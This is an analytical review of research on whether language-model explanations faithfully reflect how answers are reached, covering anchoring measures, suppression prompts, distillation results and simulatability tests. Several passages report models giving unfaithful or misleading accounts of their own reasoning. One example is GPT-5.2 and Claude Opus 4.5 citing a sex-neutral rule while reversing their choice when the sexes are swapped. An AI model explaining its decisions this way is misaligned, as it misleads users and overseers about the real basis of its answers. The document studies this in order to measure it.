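*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the influence of a visible answer on an explanation "anchoring" and measures it in three ways.

*Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's distinctive vocabulary that reappears in the explanation:

$$A_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_{w \in C(a)} \mathrm{idf}(w)\,\min\bigl(\mathrm{tf}_r(w), \mathrm{tf}_a(w)\bigr)}{\sum_{w \in C(a)} \mathrm{idf}(w)\,\mathrm{tf}_a(w)}$$

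Here $C(a)$ is the set of content words in the answer, which excludes words like "the", and $\mathrm{tf}$ counts how often a word occurs in the explanation $r$ or the answer $a$. The weight $\mathrm{idf}$ is larger for words that are rare across all the answers. The final version of the measure also filters out overlap with the question. If an answer contains three content words once each, with weights 3, 2 and 1, and the explanation uses the first and third, the score is $(3+1)/6 \approx 0.67$. A model can lower this score by using synonyms, without changing its reasoning.

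*Trajectory anchoring* measures how much the answer helps to predict the explanation. It uses entropy, written $H$, which is the uncertainty in the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy is zero if one token is certain and 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely. The experimenter takes a finished explanation, feeds the model the text up to each token, and computes the entropy of the next token with the answer absent and with it present. The score is the average difference:

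$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t} \Bigl[ H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t})\bigr) - H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, a, r_{<t})\bigr) \Bigr]$$

Doing this at every token is expensive, so Peng and colleagues use five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. An invented example with four points shows the arithmetic:

| Point in the explanation | Entropy without the answer | Entropy with the answer | Gap |
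|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 bits | 1.2 bits | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 bits | 1.1 bits | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 bits | 0.9 bits | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 bits | 0.4 bits | 0.1 |

The gaps add up to 1.4 bits, and the trajectory score is $1.4/4 = 0.35$ bits per token. The answer mainly helped to predict how the explanation began.

*Probabilistic anchoring* runs in the other direction and measures how much the explanation helps to predict the answer. Let $\ell(a \mid c)$ be the average log-probability, in bits per token, that the model gives the answer in context $c$. Then

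$$A_{\text{prob}} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\ell(a \mid x, r) - \ell(a \mid x)}{-\ell(a \mid x)}\right)$$

where the clipping sets negative scores to 0. If the explanation raises the average from $-4$ to $-1$ bits per token, the score is $(-1+4)/4 = 0.75$. The explanation has removed three quarters of the model's initial surprise at the answer.

If all the model's predictions came from one joint distribution over answers and explanations, these two measures would contain the same information. The entropy gaps in an explanation would add up, on average, to the total gain in the answer's log-probability, since both would equal the mutual information between the two texts. The scores would still differ, because one is divided by the length of the explanation and the other by the initial surprise. Real models' predictions aren't consistent across prompts in this way, so one score can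 rise while the other falls.

### What the scores are relative to

An entropy gap of 0.35 bits is hard to interpret alone, so Peng and colleagues scored four kinds of reference text. Their questions came from chatbot users, and the "answer" to each was a complete written response from Qwen3-Max, a large model. The first reference was reasoning written without that response, and the second was the response itself, used as if it were the reasoning. The last two were artificial controls, intended to raise one measure more than the other. The table gives the scores from Qwen3-8B on a scale of 0 to 100.

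| Reference text | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Zone it marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-blind reasoning | 15.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Reason |
| Answer-blind reasoning with the response added at the end | 93.8 | 69.8 | 100.0 | Encode |
| The response with its content words masked | 6.8 | 100.0 | 34.5 | Monitor |
| The response itself | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | Copy |

The zones divide a chart of trajectory anchoring against probabilistic anchoring. Explanations in the Reason zone are low on both measures, and those in the Copy zone are high on both. An explanation in the Encode zone gives the answer away but was not easy to predict from it. One in the Monitor zone was easy to predict from the answer but does not give it away.

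The zone names imply more than the measures can support. The control for the Encode zone should have low trajectory anchoring, but it scored 69.8, higher than the average for any of the prompts that Peng and colleagues later tested. An explanation in the Reason zone resembles answer-blind text on two measures, but this doesn't establish that the model reasoned its way to the answer.

The answer-blind reference may also be too weak a comparison. On Qwen3-4B, answer-blind reasoning reduced the surprise at the reference response by only about 0.3%, compared with 5.8% for explanations written with the response in view. But the answer-blind reasoning may have been leading to a different response, which would make the reference response hard to predict from it. A fairer comparison would include only answer-blind explanations that reached the same answer, which is easy to arrange for multiple-choice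 questions but hard for open-ended ones.

### Telling the model to hide the answer

If a visible answer distorts the explanation, one possible fix is to tell the model not to use it. Peng and colleagues compared four prompts that all showed the model the answer. The neutral prompt asked for a detailed explanation. A suppression prompt also told the model three times not to output or hint at anything from the solution. A stronger version added a threat of severe punishment for any leak. The fourth prompt, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning, had the model first outline steps such as "plan", "infer" and "evaluate", describing each operation without its result, and then write the explanation from the outline.

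The table gives scores on the same 0 to 100 scale. For Qwen3-4B, some are conversions of the unscaled averages.

| Prompt | Lexical (8B) | Trajectory (4B) | Trajectory (8B) | Probabilistic (4B) | Probabilistic (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 49.6 | 52.3 | 52.7 |
| Suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| Suppression with threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 49.4 | 49.1 |
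| Outline | 30.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 35.2 |

Both suppression prompts reduced the overlap in wording, so the explanations looked slightly less dependent on the answer. On Qwen3-4B, however, trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.7 with the stronger prompt, which someone checking only for leaked words would have missed. The outline lowered all three measures on both models.

The rise on Qwen3-4B was modest. The unscaled entropy gap rose about 10%, from 0.315 to 0.347, while the gap for answer-blind reasoning was 0.023. KL divergence, which compares the two sets of next-token probabilities directly, rose by only 3 to 4%. On Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose by about one point.

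The result from Qwen3-8B may not be an independent replication either. Peng and colleagues had a judge check whether each explanation still pointed towards the reference response, and the results for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are identical to three decimal places with all four prompts. The two models also have the same lexical score for the outline prompt. This suggests Qwen3-8B scored the explanations collected for Qwen3-4B. If so, most of the rise disappeared when a different model scored the same text.

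Explanations written with the outline still depended on the visible answer. A tenth of the way through, they had raised the answer's log-probability by 0.035 bits per token, compared with 0.018 for neutral explanations, and they dropped below the neutral explanations only later. When the researchers replaced the visible answer and had the model write a new explanation, the content words changed almost as much with the outline (0.856, where 1 means no overlap) as without it (0.903). The outline prompt is also far longer than the others and includes its own advice against restating the answer, so the benefit can't be attributed to the outline alone.

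### Is the rise an ironic process?

Peng and colleagues explain the effect of suppression with the psychologist Daniel Wegner's ironic process theory. A person told not to think of a white bear has to keep checking for thoughts of it, which keeps the bear in mind. A model told not to reveal an answer might similarly have to keep track of the answer to avoid writing it, and so come to depend on it more.

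Peng and colleagues' evidence for this has weakened. An earlier version of their paper reported that suppression raised probabilistic anchoring and an "entropic" score based on the shape of the uncertainty curve. After recalibrating against answer-blind reasoning, they found that ordinary suppression left the entropic score almost unchanged and that neither suppression prompt raised the probabilistic one. They concluded that the "ironic increase" was not robust and replaced the entropic score, which also depended heavily on length, with trajectory anchoring. The new measure has a much better rationale, but it is a second attempt to support the same claim. Two other prompts labelled as suppression variants scored slightly below the neutral prompt on this measure.

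The pattern may have a simpler cause. Once a neutral explanation names the answer, the answer is in the text whether or not it is also in the prompt, so the entropy gap should shrink, as it does in the worked example. If the model discusses the answer without naming it, having the answer in the prompt still makes the next phrase easier to predict, and the gap remains. Trajectory anchoring would then rise just because the answer is missing from the explanation. Word overlap and probabilistic anchoring should fall slightly for the same reason, and both did. Comparing the entropy gaps before and after each neutral explanation first names the answer would test this.

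The wording of the prompts is another possible cause. The suppression prompts dropped the neutral prompt's request to show "logical connections" and to reason from the question to the solution. They also mentioned the solution several more times. A better control would keep the neutral wording and add an instruction of equal length that bans something irrelevant.

Research on forbidden concepts gives the ironic reading only partial support. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked models to describe scenes, and either told them to include a concept, told them to avoid it, or didn't mention it. They then trained simple classifiers to detect the concept from the models' internal activity. A forbidden concept was much easier to detect than one the prompt didn't mention, but generally harder than one the model was told to include.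 The forbidden concept therefore persisted, but didn't show the rebound that Wegner described. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the answer was in the prompt in every condition, so persistence alone would not make suppression worse than the neutral prompt.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports a rebound, in which models became more likely to write a word after being told not to mention it, and traces the effect to a small set of attention heads in the middle layers. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, however, the answer's words appeared less often.

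Peng and colleagues present the monitoring account as a hypothesis. It predicts that, under suppression, the model will attend more to the answer while it explains, its internal activity will represent the answer more clearly, and altering that activity will change the explanation more. They have not tested these predictions. Their experiment shows that telling the model to hide the answer does not remove the answer's influence. The claim that this instruction strengthens the influence is based on a small effect that has at least one simpler explanation.

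### What models learn from these explanations

Another way to test whether a visible answer makes explanations worse is to train a model on explanations written with the answer visible. If they omit the steps needed to find the answer, the trained model should do badly when it has to find answers without being shown them.

Peng and colleagues trained several models on explanations of 100,000 chatbot questions. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on general questions (ArenaHard), long conversations (MultiChallenge) and the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. In the last row, a model trained to write outlines produced the explanations.

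| Training explanations | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | Not reported | Not reported | 70.0 |
| Neutral | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Suppression | 51.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| Suppression with threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Outline | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Outline, from a trained writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Suppression helped a little on general questions and hurt in long conversations. The outline did better on all three tests. The most striking result is the fall on AIME from 70.0 to 33.3, but it can't be attributed to the visible answer, because no model was trained on answer-blind explanations of the same questions. Peng and colleagues point out that the training data contained little competition-level mathematics. Explanation length could also have contributed. The explanations in the anchoring experiment averaged fewer than 400 tokens,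 and if the training explanations were similarly short, the model may have learned to stop thinking too early on hard problems.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B write explanations for 935 maths problems, once without the answer and once with the answer and a request to reach it. They kept only explanations that reached the correct answer and trained a copy of the model on each set. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on explanations written without the answer scored 95.1%, about the same as before training, while the other copy scored 78.9%. On AIME problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively.

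Length doesn't explain this gap. When Lee and colleagues cut the answer-blind explanations to the length of the others, training on them still gave 95.0%. The gap depended on the task, since they found no penalty on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science.

The wording of the request mattered far more than the visibility of the answer. With the answer still in view, an instruction to derive the result before stating it reduced the loss on MATH-500 from 16.2 points to 4.3, and two neutral instructions reduced it to 1.3 and 0.7. A model can apparently write a useful derivation with the answer in view, provided that it isn't asked to argue towards that answer. This complicates the findings of Peng and colleagues, whose suppression prompts specified what to leave out. Telling a model what to do may work better than telling it what to avoid, although the two groups measured different things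 and neither tested the other's prompts.

Lee and colleagues also counted how often an explanation stated the final answer in its first fifth. The rate was 26.6% for answer-blind explanations and 47.4% for those written towards the answer. After training, the copies wrote their own explanations without seeing an answer, and their rates were 36.5% and 48.7% respectively. The habit of stating the answer early had carried over to questions where no answer was provided. However, an early answer is poor evidence that any single explanation was written towards the answer, because more than a quarter of the answer-blind explanations had one too.

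Other experiments found similar carry-over. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), student models learned from the feedback of a teacher model that could see solutions. Some students then referred to "the given solution" on tests that included no solution. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that a teacher with richer hints writes shorter reasoning with fewer expressions of doubt, which may deprive the student of practice in handling uncertainty.

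A visible answer need not produce bad training data, however. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a teacher model both the question and the solution, and rewarded it for explanations that made the solution likely for a student. Repeating the solution would have earned that reward too, so they subtracted a penalty based on the difference between two sets of next-token probabilities for the explanation:

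$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, a, r_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t})\bigr)$$

The penalty is large when the teacher, which is given the solution, writes something to which the student assigns a low probability based on the question and the explanation so far. This is close to using trajectory anchoring as a training signal. A student with 7 billion parameters improved from 10.0% to 23.3% on AIME 2024, and one with 32 billion improved from 26.7% to 66.7%. Both results beat training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, but only by one problem out of 30. These students also started out weaker than Qwen3-8B in the other experiments, so they had more room to improve and less existing ability to lose.

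### Reading an anchoring score

Sound reasoning also makes its answer predictable. A correct multiplication of 12 by 12 should make 144 almost certain by the last line, so it gets a high probabilistic score whether or not the model saw the answer beforehand. The absolute score therefore can't identify a rationalisation. The explanation should instead be compared with answer-blind explanations that reached the same answer to the same question, to see whether it scores higher.

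Trajectory anchoring also needs a control for the extra text, since adding almost any text to a prompt can change a model's entropies. The experimenter can insert the answer to an unrelated question and subtract its effect. A related result in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) suggests that this control is worthwhile. Teachers that saw an unrelated problem and its solution produced better students than teachers that saw only the correct answer to the problem at hand.

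The 0 to 100 scores also depend on what the researchers chose to compare. Peng and colleagues set 0 at the average for answer-blind reasoning and 50 at the median of their four prompts, so adding a fifth prompt could change every score. The scale makes small effects look large. On Qwen3-4B, the neutral prompt had a probabilistic score of 52.3, although its explanations removed only 5.8% of the surprise at the answer. Anyone using these measures should report the unscaled values too.

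Both probability-based measures require access to token probabilities, and the entropies require the probability of every possible next token. An experimenter without that access can score the text with an open model, but the result then measures how predictable the text is to the open model, which may differ from how predictable it is to the original model.

Nor is strong dependence on the answer always a fault. Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023), in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, start from the opposite premise, that a faithful explanation of a label should depend strongly on that label. They trained a model to be as uncertain as possible about the explanation when the label was hidden, by adding this term to the quantity that training minimises:

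$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLR}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-H(r \mid x)\bigr]$$

This pushes the model towards what Peng and colleagues would call high anchoring. The two groups want different things from an explanation. Zhao and Daumé argued that an explanation for a particular label should not fit the other labels equally well. When an explanation is meant to show how to find an unknown answer, each step should make sense before the answer is known. An explanation that depends on the label can still be unfaithful, because a model can tailor a false reason to each label.

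Finally, a high score for explanations written with a visible answer is not direct evidence about reasoning written without one. The prompt for an ordinary chain of thought contains no answer for the experimenter to remove. If the model has settled on an answer internally, that answer can affect its predictions even in the "answer-blind" calculation. Adding the same answer to the prompt might then barely change the entropies, and a rationalisation would receive a low trajectory score.

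## Testing what each explanation lets a reader predict

An explanation can be true even if a visible answer influenced its wording. Simulatability tests more directly what the explanation conveys, because a reader with an accurate account of how a model decides should be better at predicting its decisions. The test uses only text, so it works on closed models and on explanations written before or after the answer.

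It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. An observer, who may be a person or another language model, predicts one of the model's answers without reading the explanation.
3. The observer reads the explanation and predicts again.
4. The experimenter compares both predictions with what the model really answered.

Over many questions, the value of the explanations is the simulatability gain:

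$$G = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

If the observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 78% of the time with them, the gain is 8 percentage points. Reporting only the 78% would overstate how much the explanations help, because it includes predictions that the observer could have made from the question alone.

### Explanations that give the answer away

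In early versions of the test, the observer tried to predict the answer being explained, so the explanation "The answer is B" would earn a perfect score. Wiegreffe and colleagues' measure had the same weakness.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for this. Their observer was a small T5 model, which they trained to predict another T5 model's answers from the question, the explanation or both. They counted an explanation as leaking if the observer could name the answer from the explanation alone. They then measured the gain separately for explanations that leaked ($\mathrm{LAS}_1$) and those that did not ($\mathrm{LAS}_0$), and averaged the two:

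$$\mathrm{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{LAS}_0 + \mathrm{LAS}_1\right)$$

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak. With those 80, the observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 95%, and with the other 20 it falls from 60% to 55%. The simple gain over all 100 is 19 points, but the adjusted score is $(25-5)/2 = 10$. The adjusted score weights the two groups equally, so the leaking explanations don't dominate it just because they are common.

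By this measure, explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% of the time on e-SNLI, so Hase and colleagues don't treat leaking as a fault in itself. But because the score weights leaking and non-leaking explanations equally, half of it depends on very few examples when nearly every explanation leaks. That may be why some of their confidence intervals are so wide.

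They compared four arrangements of answer and explanation. The table gives adjusted scores in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Arrangement | e-SNLI | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation, then an answer based on the question and the explanation | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
| Answer, then explanation | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
| An explanation for every option, then a choice among the options | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 |
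| Answer and explanation produced separately from the question | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 |
| Explanations written by people | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that "rationalising" models, which generate explanations from the question and an answer, do better than "reasoning" models, which generate them from the question alone. The table doesn't support the claim that answering first gives better explanations, because the best rationalising model explained every option before it chose one, and the worst reasoning model never used its explanation to answer. Only the top two rows match the explanation-first and answer-first conditions. Answering first scores higher on e-SNLI and lower on CoS-E, and the intervals overlap on both datasets.

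The automated observer also only roughly approximated a human one. Three of the researchers took the observer's role on 600 items. Their judgements had a rank correlation with the T5 model's of 0.53 for whether an explanation leaked the answer, but only 0.29 for the gain on individual items. Crowdworkers' ratings of explanation quality had little relation to the adjusted score and were most closely associated with leakage. People apparently prefer explanations that reveal the answer, which is another reason not to use their ratings to judge faithfulness.

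### Asking about a different question

Later studies mostly avoid this leak by having the observer predict the model's answer to a counterfactual input, an altered version of the original question. The observer sees the original question and the model's answer with or without the explanation, so an explanation that restates the answer gives them no new information.

Suppose a model rejects a job applicant and explains that it ignored the applicant's gender. A reader who believes this will predict the same decision for an otherwise identical applicant of another gender. If the model accepts that applicant, the explanation has misled the reader. This test requires the reader to apply the whole explanation, whereas other tests edit the input to check one stated reason.

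The altered question has to be close enough to the original for the explanation to apply. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* repeats an example from earlier work in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one gram. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which no explanation of the first answer would mention.

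An explanation can still leak information in another way, by happening to contain the answer to the altered question. This matters when comparing explanations written before an answer with those written after it.

### Chains of thought against post-hoc explanations

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares the two kinds of explanation on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Hong and Roth collected a chain of thought and a post-hoc explanation for each question from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. They also made seven sets of altered questions. Language models wrote three freely, and the other four followed fixed patterns, such as replacing a key term with a near-synonym or changing "all" to "some".

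Two language models of different strength acted as observers. Explanations were almost equally useful to them whether they were written before or after the answer. The weaker observer gained 30.2 points on average from chains of thought and 31.5 from post-hoc explanations, while the stronger one gained 14.9 and 15.6.

The size of these gains is harder to interpret. On questions with added background facts, the weaker observer was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, worse than tossing a coin. Hong and Roth report separately how often the observers made a guess, so declining to guess probably counted as an error. If so, the explanations may have made the observers more willing to guess without making their guesses much more accurate.

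Results from 28 people, who always had to guess, fit this reading. They predicted GPT-4's answers to 100 altered questions of each type, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when they read the explanations. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read that mail carriers had a less dangerous job than some others, inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and dropped a correct prediction. The automated observer agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so its large gains are weak evidence of what people would learn from the same text.

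*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a second study by the same researchers, found a big difference between explaining before the answer and explaining after it. The study used SQuAD 2.0, in which each question is about a short passage and some questions can't be answered from the passage. Hong and Roth formed 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage. A model answered and explained one question of each pair, and GPT-5-mini, as the observer, predicted the model's answer to the other.

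The study also included verbalised attributions, which are based on a separate tool's measurements rather than the model's own account of itself. The tool altered parts of the passage, measured how much each change affected the answer, and ranked the parts by influence. A fixed template then turned the top-ranked part into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentence". The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

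| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word, quoted | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by another model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Chains of thought produced gains about five to seven times as large as those from post-hoc explanations. With DeepSeek-R1 as the observer, the ratio for Llama was even higher, with gains of 17.9 points from chains of thought and 1.6 from post-hoc explanations. Hong and Roth conclude that chains of thought carry a much stronger signal about the model.

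An explanation may help the observer mostly by revealing what is in the passage. The prompts that Hong and Roth print for the observer contain both questions and the model's answer, but not the passage, so any explanation that quotes the passage gives the observer facts that only the model had. In one of their examples, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the observer predicted 1890. When it saw the chain of thought, which mentioned that the passage covers only an Office of *Western* Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. That detail reveals rather little about how the model decides.

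The chain-of-thought prompt also required the model to cite evidence from the passage step by step, while the post-hoc prompt asked for one to three sentences on why the answer followed. Even a random sentence from the passage added 4.5 points for Llama, more than Llama's own post-hoc explanation did. The influential sentence added much more than the random one, so relevance matters as well. A fair comparison of explanations written before and after the answer would give the observer the passage and use the same wording to ask for evidence in both cases.

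Hong and Roth also gave the observer chains of thought written by a different model from the one whose answers it was predicting. When predicting Llama's answers, the observer gained 24.0 points from Llama's own chains, 22.8 from Qwen's and 19.0 from Mistral's. Across the three models, a model's own chains gave an advantage of 1.3 to 3.1 points over the average of the other two. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on which model had written the chain.

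They also trained small "student" models to imitate each larger model, with or without its explanations as training material, and tested the students on new questions with the passage included. For Llama, training on chains of thought improved imitation by 15.3 points, while training on post-hoc explanations improved it by 0.5. For Mistral, the improvements were 3.3 and 4.3 points, respectively. Every student had the passage, so quoting it can't explain the Llama result, and chains of thought may have a real advantage for some models. The StrategyQA result and the Mistral students suggest that this advantage is not general.

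### Normalised simulatability gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, is the largest study of this kind and concerns only explanatory faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues expect, as Siegel and colleagues do, that stronger models will depend less on written reasoning, but they argue that we will still want those models' explanations to be accurate.

The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets consist of records about people, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. The model had to predict, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave or whether someone earns more than $50,000. For the seventh, the model had to say which group of people a self-driving car with failed brakes should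 hit.

For the six sets of records, the altered question was a real record that differed from the original in at most two features. This avoids impossible cases such as an executive on an entry-level salary, which can arise when a program edits one feature at a time. It also tests whether an explanation covers combinations of features.

Five language models acted as observers. Each saw the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and made one prediction with the explanation and one without. Because an observer who is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, the researchers divided the gain by the most it could have been:

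$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

For GPT-5.2, the observers were right 72.50% of the time without its explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain was 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) was $9.55/27.50 \approx 34.7\%$, a net reduction of about a third in the observers' errors.

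All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Scores rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. A model that sometimes answers the same question differently cannot score 100%. By sampling repeated answers, the researchers estimated that a perfect observer could reach 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so inconsistent answers explain only part of the shortfall.

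Scores varied widely by topic. The mean was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma 3 model made the observers' predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on these dilemmas. In a smaller test on questions about social stereotypes, the two models also scored low, at 2.9% and 9.4%. Explanations seem to be least informative about moral and social judgements, where a reader might most want to know the real reasons.

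The observers' own habits account for some of the gain. When the model's answer had stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it, with rates varying across observers. Seeing a changed question may lead an observer to expect a changed answer, and a text that argues for the original answer could counteract this even if it doesn't describe the model accurately. In the StrategyQA experiment, observers instead tended to repeat the original answer, and explanations usually reduced this tendency.

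Stronger observers gained less from the explanations. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash each improved by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the three open models, although the researchers tested the stronger pair on far fewer predictions. The stronger pair also had a higher baseline, but their gains were still smaller after normalisation, at about 24% compared with 34% for the open models. An explanation's score therefore depends partly on how much its reader could have predicted without it.

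These scores don't show which order is better, because the researchers varied at random whether the model answered before or after it explained, and the headline figures average over the two orders. They also compared the Qwen 3 models' displayed explanations with their private reasoning traces, and the displayed explanations were consistently more useful to the observers. Observers may have found the relevant parts of the displayed explanations more easily, because the traces were about five times as long and the prompt had asked the models to describe the influential factors only in the displayed text. The traces could therefore be closer to the process that produced an answer and still be less helpful for predicting the next one.

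### Explanations that mislead every observer

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. The share of these explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 6.4%.

In one of the car dilemmas, four men were in the car and four women were crossing on a red signal. Staying on course would kill the men, and swerving would kill the women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that a car should not deliberately turn into pedestrians when the number of deaths is the same. A reader would expect the same choice with the sexes swapped, but when the women were in the car and the men were crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal. Neither explanation mentioned sex as a reason.

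In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the altered record had a different education level or occupation, but not when it had a different sex, race or age. Most of them therefore probably don't hide a social bias. Instead, the models seem to have trouble describing how they weigh the features most relevant to the task.

The definition is also broader than its name suggests, since it requires only that all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. They may already have been wrong before reading it, or the model may have given an unusual answer to the altered question that time. To count explanations that misled their readers, an experimenter could include only cases where most observers were right without the explanation and the model gives the same answer to the altered question when asked repeatedly.

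### An explanation from a different model

A positive score shows that the explanation helped the observer, but not that the model was reporting on itself, because any sensible argument for the answer might help just as much. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question. They used the three strongest models in each family and left out observers from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation. The table gives the average NSG.

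| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage (points) | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

In every family, observers predicted a model's answers better from its own explanations than from another model's, and none of the confidence intervals for the advantage include zero. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been at the company for under two years. Sonnet stressed that her pay and position were low for her age and education. In an altered version of her record, she had a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 then predicted that she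 would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other's.

Such cases are the exception. Another model's explanation kept 88% to 95% of the score, so observers could have learned most of what they did from a different model that gave the same answer. The reasoning chains on SQuAD gave similar results. The comparable figure for how much information a model has about its own decisions is therefore closer to 3 points than to the NSG of 35%.

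The other 90% may still be accurate. If two models both judge that a patient is at risk because of high glucose levels, each can correctly describe its own reasoning and the two explanations will be interchangeable. We would expect a small advantage if models mostly report accurately on reasons they share, but also if they mostly write what any well-informed writer would say about the case. The swap can't distinguish these possibilities when the shared reasons are also the plausible ones.

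Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning that a model has information about its decisions that an outsider lacks. This information can't come only from the private reasoning trace, which a model can read when it writes the displayed explanation. The Gemma 3 models don't write a trace and still had an advantage of 1.7 points, although this was the smallest of the five. Turning reasoning off gave mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4.5's advantage was 3.4 points without a trace and 4.9 to 6.5 with one. GPT-5.2's was 8.9 points without a trace and 4.7 to 6.6 with one, but the 8.9 figure is very uncertain.

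The advantage need not come from introspection, either. Mayne and colleagues note that a model may have learned facts about its own tendencies during training. A model that often gives a lot of weight to job tenure could mention tenure for that reason, without access to what happened on this occasion. The advantage could also come from the order of writing, since roughly half of the explanations came before the answer and may have helped to produce it. An explanation that pushed the model towards its answer would naturally be more informative about that model than another model's explanation.

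*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* goes too far in claiming that this information can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. The outside model had given the same answer to one question and explained its own decision, not the other model's. It had not seen how the other model answered anything else. An outsider who studied a few hundred of GPT-5.2's answers might notice how heavily it weighs tenure and write a better explanation than GPT-5.2 does. With this harder control, the advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points might disappear.

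### Observers that answer the question themselves

Nearly all of these results depend on language models as observers. A person who doesn't know the answer has to rely on the explanation, but a capable model can answer the question itself and predict that the other model will give the same answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found signs that this happens often.

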